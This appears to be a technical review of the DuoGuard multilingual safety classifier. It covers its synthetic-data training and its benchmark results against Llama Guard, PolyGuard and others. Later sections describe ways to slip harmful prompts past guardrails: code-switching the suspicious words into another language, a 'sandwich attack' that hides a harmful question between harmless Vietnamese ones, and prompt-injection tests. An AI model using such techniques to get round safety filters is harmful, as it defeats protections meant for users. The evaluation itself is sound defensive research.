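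In one example from the paper, the seed was a crude English insult saying that certain people know nothing. One German text that fooled the classifier was a garbled sentence that the researchers translate as "Stink bugs don't know anything about nasty shits". They did not select another text, a fluent sentence about arrogant idiots who claim to know everything. Deng and colleagues argue that jumbled texts like the first resemble real messages and make the classifier more robust. That may be right, since people do type badly. The example also illustrates the labelling problem, because a reader could reasonably doubt that a confused remark about stink bugs is harmful. The classifier may have been right to pass it, but the loop trained the next one to flag it.

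### How much credit belongs to reinforcement learning

The first-round gain, from 63.3 to 70.8, came from prompting Dolphin and selecting from its output. Reinforcement learning did not cause it, although the paper's original title calls DuoGuard "RL-driven". In Algorithm 1, Dolphin generates the first round's texts before it has had any DPO training, so the trained generator cannot affect the results until round two.

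The final scores average about 73.4 over the four languages. If the 70.8 covers the same languages, round two added about 2.6 points, roughly a quarter of the total gain from synthetic data. DPO contributed at most that much, and possibly less, because Dolphin would have written new texts in round two even without it. The improved classifier would have made some new mistakes on those texts, and those mistakes would have been useful training data.

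A fair test of the generator's DPO training would run round two with both the trained generator and the original, and keep the same number of texts from each. Deng and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't compare their method with translating the English seed data, although they describe translation as one of the most widely used ways to make synthetic data. Translation would take less work and stay closer to the original meaning, which would make the inherited labels more reliable. But it would miss the expressions and topics specific to German or Spanish speakers that the generator is instructed to include. Without this comparison, a developer can't tell whether running a generator and a classifier against each other is worth the extra work.

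Outside researchers could test part of this with the data on the DuoGuard page. They could translate the seeds, train a classifier of the same size on the translations, and compare it with one trained on the first-round texts. Testing DPO's contribution would take more work, because the released texts all come from the round before DPO had any effect.

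## How does DuoGuard perform in later tests and in other languages?

Three research groups have since compared DuoGuard with Llama Guard 3 8B on tests they chose, and none found the large lead that Deng and colleagues reported. Llama Guard 3 usually does better on requests for harmful help, and DuoGuard does better on toxic language. DuoGuard is also much less accurate in several languages for which it had no safety training. Each group was introducing its own guardrail, so it had a reason to pick tests that suited that guardrail. It had less reason to favour Llama Guard over DuoGuard, so the comparison between those two is more trustworthy than the results for the group's own guardrail.

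### Why the ranking reverses on CREST's tests

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, ran the 0.5B DuoGuard on six sets of English prompts and on machine translations of them. These are the average F1 scores:

| Language | DuoGuard 0.5B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2 | 85.8 | 12.6 |
| French | 73.8 | 84.1 | 10.3 |
| German | 76.9 | 82.8 | 5.9 |
| Spanish | 74.1 | 83.5 | 9.3 |
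| Portuguese | 67.4 | 82.8 | 15.4 |
| Italian | 61.4 | 84.0 | 22.5 |

In the DuoGuard paper, DuoGuard was ahead by 11.5 points in English. The English scores on the individual sets help explain the reversal:

| Set | Contents | DuoGuard 0.5B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful only | 68.9 | 98.1 |
| StrongReject | harmful only | 87.0 | 98.2 |
| RedTeam2k | harmful only | 72.9 | 70.8 |
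| JBB-Judge | harmful only | 60.6 | 83.1 |
| JBB-Behaviors | harmful and harmless | 71.0 | 88.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | harmful and harmless | 78.7 | 76.3 |

Four of the six test sets contain only unsafe prompts, so a classifier can't make false positives on them and its recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). By this formula, DuoGuard caught 53% of the HarmBench prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 96%. If half the texts in the other two sets were unsafe, a classifier that flagged everything would have an average F1 of 89 across the six sets, higher than Llama Guard's.

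The lack of safe prompts is probably not the main reason for the reversal, though. Llama Guard 3 also leads by 17 points on JBB-Behaviors, where false alarms count. Bansal and Mishra also used Cultural Kaleidoscope, another harmful-only set, whose questions touch on culture-specific sensitivities. DuoGuard scored 76.6 on it, the highest of seven guardrails, and Llama Guard scored 26.9.

The subject matter of the test sets probably matters more. In the DuoGuard paper's English tests, the model's three largest leads were on RTP-LX, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and its training data included the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. CREST's six test sets include none of these three and lean towards direct requests for harmful help.

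These results reflect better on DuoGuard's language training than on its ranking. Llama Guard's lead is smaller in French, German and Spanish than in English, and DuoGuard scores higher in German than in English. Because the test sets are mostly harmful prompts, the higher German score could just mean that DuoGuard flags more German text of every kind. Still, the results show no sign of the weakness in German that Deng and colleagues set out to fix.

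### A near tie on existing multilingual benchmarks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested the 1.5B DuoGuard on six existing multilingual benchmarks, two of which have separate scores for prompts and replies. Their F1 scores, multiplied by 100, are:

| Test | DuoGuard 1.5B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, replies | 73 | 61 | +12 |
| RTP-LX | 75 | 64 | +11 |
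| XSafety | 33 | 23 | +10 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | 72 | 73 | −1 |
| Nemotron, prompts | 67 | 72 | −5 |
| MultiJail | 58 | 63 | −5 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, replies | 45 | 63 | −18 |
| CSRT (mixed-language prompts) | 42 | 61 | −19 |
| Average | 58 | 60 | −2 |

The leads on RTP-LX and XSafety agree with the original paper. DuoGuard also compares well with Meta's models, since Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, averaged only 55. It does less well against newer multilingual models. PolyGuard-Qwen averaged 77, and BabelGuard-7B, the larger of the two models that Zhao and colleagues introduce, averaged 82. Size does not explain the whole gap, because the 0.6B version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard averaged 67. BabelGuard probably gained some advantage from its training data, which included 25,000 examples from PolyGuard's training set.

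Bo Li co-wrote both the DuoGuard paper and the later BabelSafe paper, so it is less likely that the BabelSafe team ran DuoGuard incorrectly. BabelSafe reported an unflattering result for DuoGuard despite the shared author.

DuoGuard was the fastest of the models that Zhao and colleagues timed. On the same type of GPU, its 1.5B version took 21 milliseconds per text, Llama Guard 3 8B took 111, and PolyGuard-Qwen took 773. PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 was 19 points higher than DuoGuard's, but it took about 37 times as long.

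The BabelSafe team also built a benchmark from AI laws and guidelines in 13 language settings. An earlier version of the paper, which called the benchmark ML-Bench and also covered Hindi, reports recall and false positive rates for every model. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged between 45% and 47% of the texts in every group, safe or unsafe, which is close to chance. Deng and colleagues' odd scores for the same model fit this pattern. The model may be that poor, but its much better results on GuardBench suggest that the two projects may have shared a faulty set-up.

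### Prompts and replies

DuoGuard takes one text at a time, so it probably struggles with replies that are harmful only in context. On PolyGuardPrompts, its F1 is 72 for prompts but only 45 for replies, while Llama Guard 3 scores 73 and 63. PolyGuard avoids this problem because, according to Mozilla.ai's *PolyGuard* page, it can take a request and its reply together and give a verdict on each.

On Nemotron, by contrast, DuoGuard scored higher on replies than on prompts, and it beat Llama Guard on replies by 12 points. More of the Nemotron replies may be recognisably harmful without the question, but that is a guess. The results on the two datasets differ too much to show how well DuoGuard screens replies in general.

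DuoGuard did far worse on the replies written for ML-Bench, where it flagged only 2% of the unsafe replies but 11% of the safe ones. This test was very hard. The researchers wrote the replies to be close to the line between obeying and breaking a rule, and Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 5% of the unsafe ones. In the later version of the benchmark, individual human annotators agreed with the reply labels only 73% of the time. Many of the rules also concern matters for which DuoGuard has no category, such as human oversight of AI systems.

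On prompts from the same benchmark, DuoGuard flagged requests more often than Llama Guard 3 8B. Zhao and colleagues disguised some unsafe requests as routine professional or bureaucratic enquiries. DuoGuard caught 21% of these, while Llama Guard caught 3%. But DuoGuard also flagged 10% of the matching safe requests, compared with 1% for Llama Guard.

### False alarms on harmless English prompts

Mozilla.ai's *DuoGuard* page reports false positive rates, which the original comparison with Llama Guard left out. DuoGuard wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 24.2% of those in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that a language model wrote to sound harmful.

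The 2.8% false-alarm rate on XSTest helps explain DuoGuard's F1 of 82.3 on that test in the original paper, about six points below Llama Guard 3 8B. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, so DuoGuard wrongly flagged seven safe ones. If Deng and colleagues used the same English prompts and got the same seven false alarms, an F1 of 82.3 would mean DuoGuard caught about 145 of the 200 unsafe prompts, or 72%. Most of its errors on XSTest would then be unsafe prompts it missed. The precautions against reacting to words like "kill" seem to have worked on short questions of this kind.

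DuoGuard did less well on OR-Bench, where it flagged about one harmless prompt in four. The exact rate on Mozilla.ai's page equals 23 out of 95, which suggests a small sample. If there were only 95 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%. Even 17% would be a nuisance for a service whose users often ask about drugs, weapons or computer security for legitimate reasons.

Mozilla.ai also tested DuoGuard on prompt injection, which is text written to override a chatbot's instructions. DuoGuard flagged only 1% of harmless prompts that resemble such attacks, but it caught only 47% of the attacks in a set from Gandalf, a game where players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Its jailbreak category is therefore a poor substitute for a dedicated injection detector.

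### Languages without safety training

DuoGuard had safety training in only four of the 29 languages its base model supports, though Bansal and Mishra list it as supporting all 29. Italian and Portuguese are not among the four. Although they are close relatives of French and Spanish, DuoGuard scored about 12 points lower in Italian than in French and about 7 points lower in Portuguese than in Spanish. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained for both Italian and Portuguese, showed little difference within either pair.

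Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, tested the 0.5B DuoGuard in more distant languages. They divided the languages by whether their own guardrail had trained on them, so DuoGuard's training languages appear on both sides of the divide:

| Test | Languages | DuoGuard 0.5B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| MultiJail | Swahili, Italian, Korean | 30.2 | 75.3 |
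| Aya | English, Arabic, Spanish, Russian | 58.6 | 79.2 |
| Aya | Hindi, French, Serbian | 44.5 | 82.0 |
| RTP-LX | English, Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese | 61.0 | 45.8 |
| RTP-LX | French, Hindi, Swahili | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| XSafety | English, Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese | 66.6 | 61.9 |
| XSafety | Hindi, French, Japanese | 61.7 | 60.9 |

The second row is the clearest test because DuoGuard had no safety training in any of the three languages there. MultiJail contains only unsafe prompts, so an F1 of 30.2 means DuoGuard caught roughly 18% of them, against 60% for Llama Guard 3. DuoGuard beat Llama Guard 3 on the English version by 90.6 to 80.7, so the weakness is specific to language. On RTP-LX, DuoGuard's usual advantage on toxic language disappears in the group with Hindi and Swahili, even though that group also includes French.

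XSafety is an exception, with only a small drop between the two groups. Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on how researchers prepare it. DuoGuard scored 48.5 on the English version in its original paper and 75.7 in tests by Yang and colleagues, who used only some of the benchmark's topics and counted every prompt as unsafe. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly, even when the model and benchmark have the same names.

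There is even less evidence on low-resource languages. Swahili is the closest to a direct test, but the reported averages combine it with better-resourced languages. Bansal and Mishra tested their own model in 11 languages that they class as low-resource, including Hausa, Pashto, Sinhala and Javanese, but did not run DuoGuard or the other guardrails because these didn't support most of those languages. Leaving them out was fair to those models, but a chatbot's users can type in Hausa whether or not the guardrail supports it. BabelSafe doesn't show how DuoGuard performs in low-resource languages either, because its languages are mostly well resourced and its appendix gives scores by language only for BabelGuard-7B, which got between 95 and 99 on the simplest prompts in all 13 settings.

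Other guardrails tend to do worse outside English. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama Guard caught 59% of unsafe prompts in English and 50% in a test with Southeast Asian languages, while OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 60% to 29%. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, reports that every family of models it tested did best in English. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages, but DuoGuard is not among the specialised guardrails it lists, which include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and PolyGuard. DuoGuard had safety training in only four languages, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to avoid a similar drop.

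### Prompts that mix languages

Code-switching, or mixing languages in one text, is common among bilingual speakers and can get a harmful request past a filter. The CSRT dataset tests this with harmful prompts that combine words from up to ten languages. Bansal and Mishra measured an F1 of 53.1 for DuoGuard on CSRT and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3, which means that DuoGuard caught 36% of the prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 62%.

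Yang and colleagues built a milder version by mixing English with one other language at a time. In one example, the question "How to bypass the bank's credit check?" is in English except for "bypass" and "credit check", which are in Chinese. The replaced words are the ones that make the request suspicious, which may be why the technique works. On MultiJail prompts altered this way, DuoGuard fell from 90.6 to 71.2, while Llama Guard 3 fell only from 80.7 to 77.1. On XSafety prompts, DuoGuard fell from 75.7 to 70.2 but stayed ahead of Llama Guard, which fell from 64.5 to 61.1.

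A simpler attack was much more effective. Yang and colleagues placed each harmful question between harmless questions in Vietnamese, which they call a sandwich attack. DuoGuard's average F1 on MultiJail fell from 51.9 to 0.6, so it caught almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 fell from 77.1 to 8.7. MrGuard, which writes a short explanation before its verdict, still scored 92.4. An operator could defend DuoGuard by splitting each message into sentences and checking them separately, but this would lose some context and create more chances for a false alarm.

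### Translation and transfer as alternatives

DuoGuard's loop needs a generator that writes well in the target language, whereas translating existing labelled data needs only a good translator. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combined real multilingual conversations with translations of an English safety dataset to assemble 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages.

The smallest PolyGuard model is also a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which makes it the closest available match for DuoGuard. On Bansal and Mishra's six sets, it compares with DuoGuard as follows:

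| Language | DuoGuard 0.5B | PolyGuard 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 73.8 | 86.6 |
| German | 76.9 | 84.7 |
| Spanish | 74.1 | 86.6 |
| Portuguese | 67.4 | 85.3 |
| Italian | 61.4 | 86.0 |

Deng and colleagues did not compare their generator with translation, and comparing DuoGuard with PolyGuard is only a rough substitute. The two models were trained on different English data with different labels, and PolyGuard's lead is about as large in English as in French. But PolyGuard scores nearly the same in all five languages, so training on translated data at least did not make it much worse outside English.

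Translating a whole dataset also gives every language the same mix of safe and unsafe examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a 0.8B guardrail trained in 46 languages, warns that without this balance a classifier may learn to treat a language itself as a sign that text is unsafe. DuoGuard's seed data lacked this balance, since several of its French sources contained only harmless text.

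CREST goes further by training on a few languages and relying on transfer to related ones. Bansal and Mishra translated a set of prompts into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, an older multilingual model that turns text into lists of numbers. They averaged these lists for each language and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters. Hindi, for example, was grouped with Marathi and Sinhala. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in all, translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them, and trained XLM-R as a classifier.

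In one experiment, a model trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 across six languages in the Hindi cluster, compared with 82.7 for a model trained only on Chinese. Training on Hindi worked about as well for Sindhi (86.1) as training on Sindhi (85.6). But in the East and Southeast Asian cluster, the Chinese-trained model beat the Hindi-trained one by less than a point, so training on a language from the same cluster does not always make much difference.

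The larger CREST model averaged between 82.6 and 86.3 in the 11 low-resource languages, close to its 86.3 in English. These averages come from the same six test sets, four of which contain no harmless prompts and so cannot measure false alarms. On JBB-Behaviors, where half of the prompts are harmless, the model scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, compared with 66.7 for a classifier that flags every prompt.
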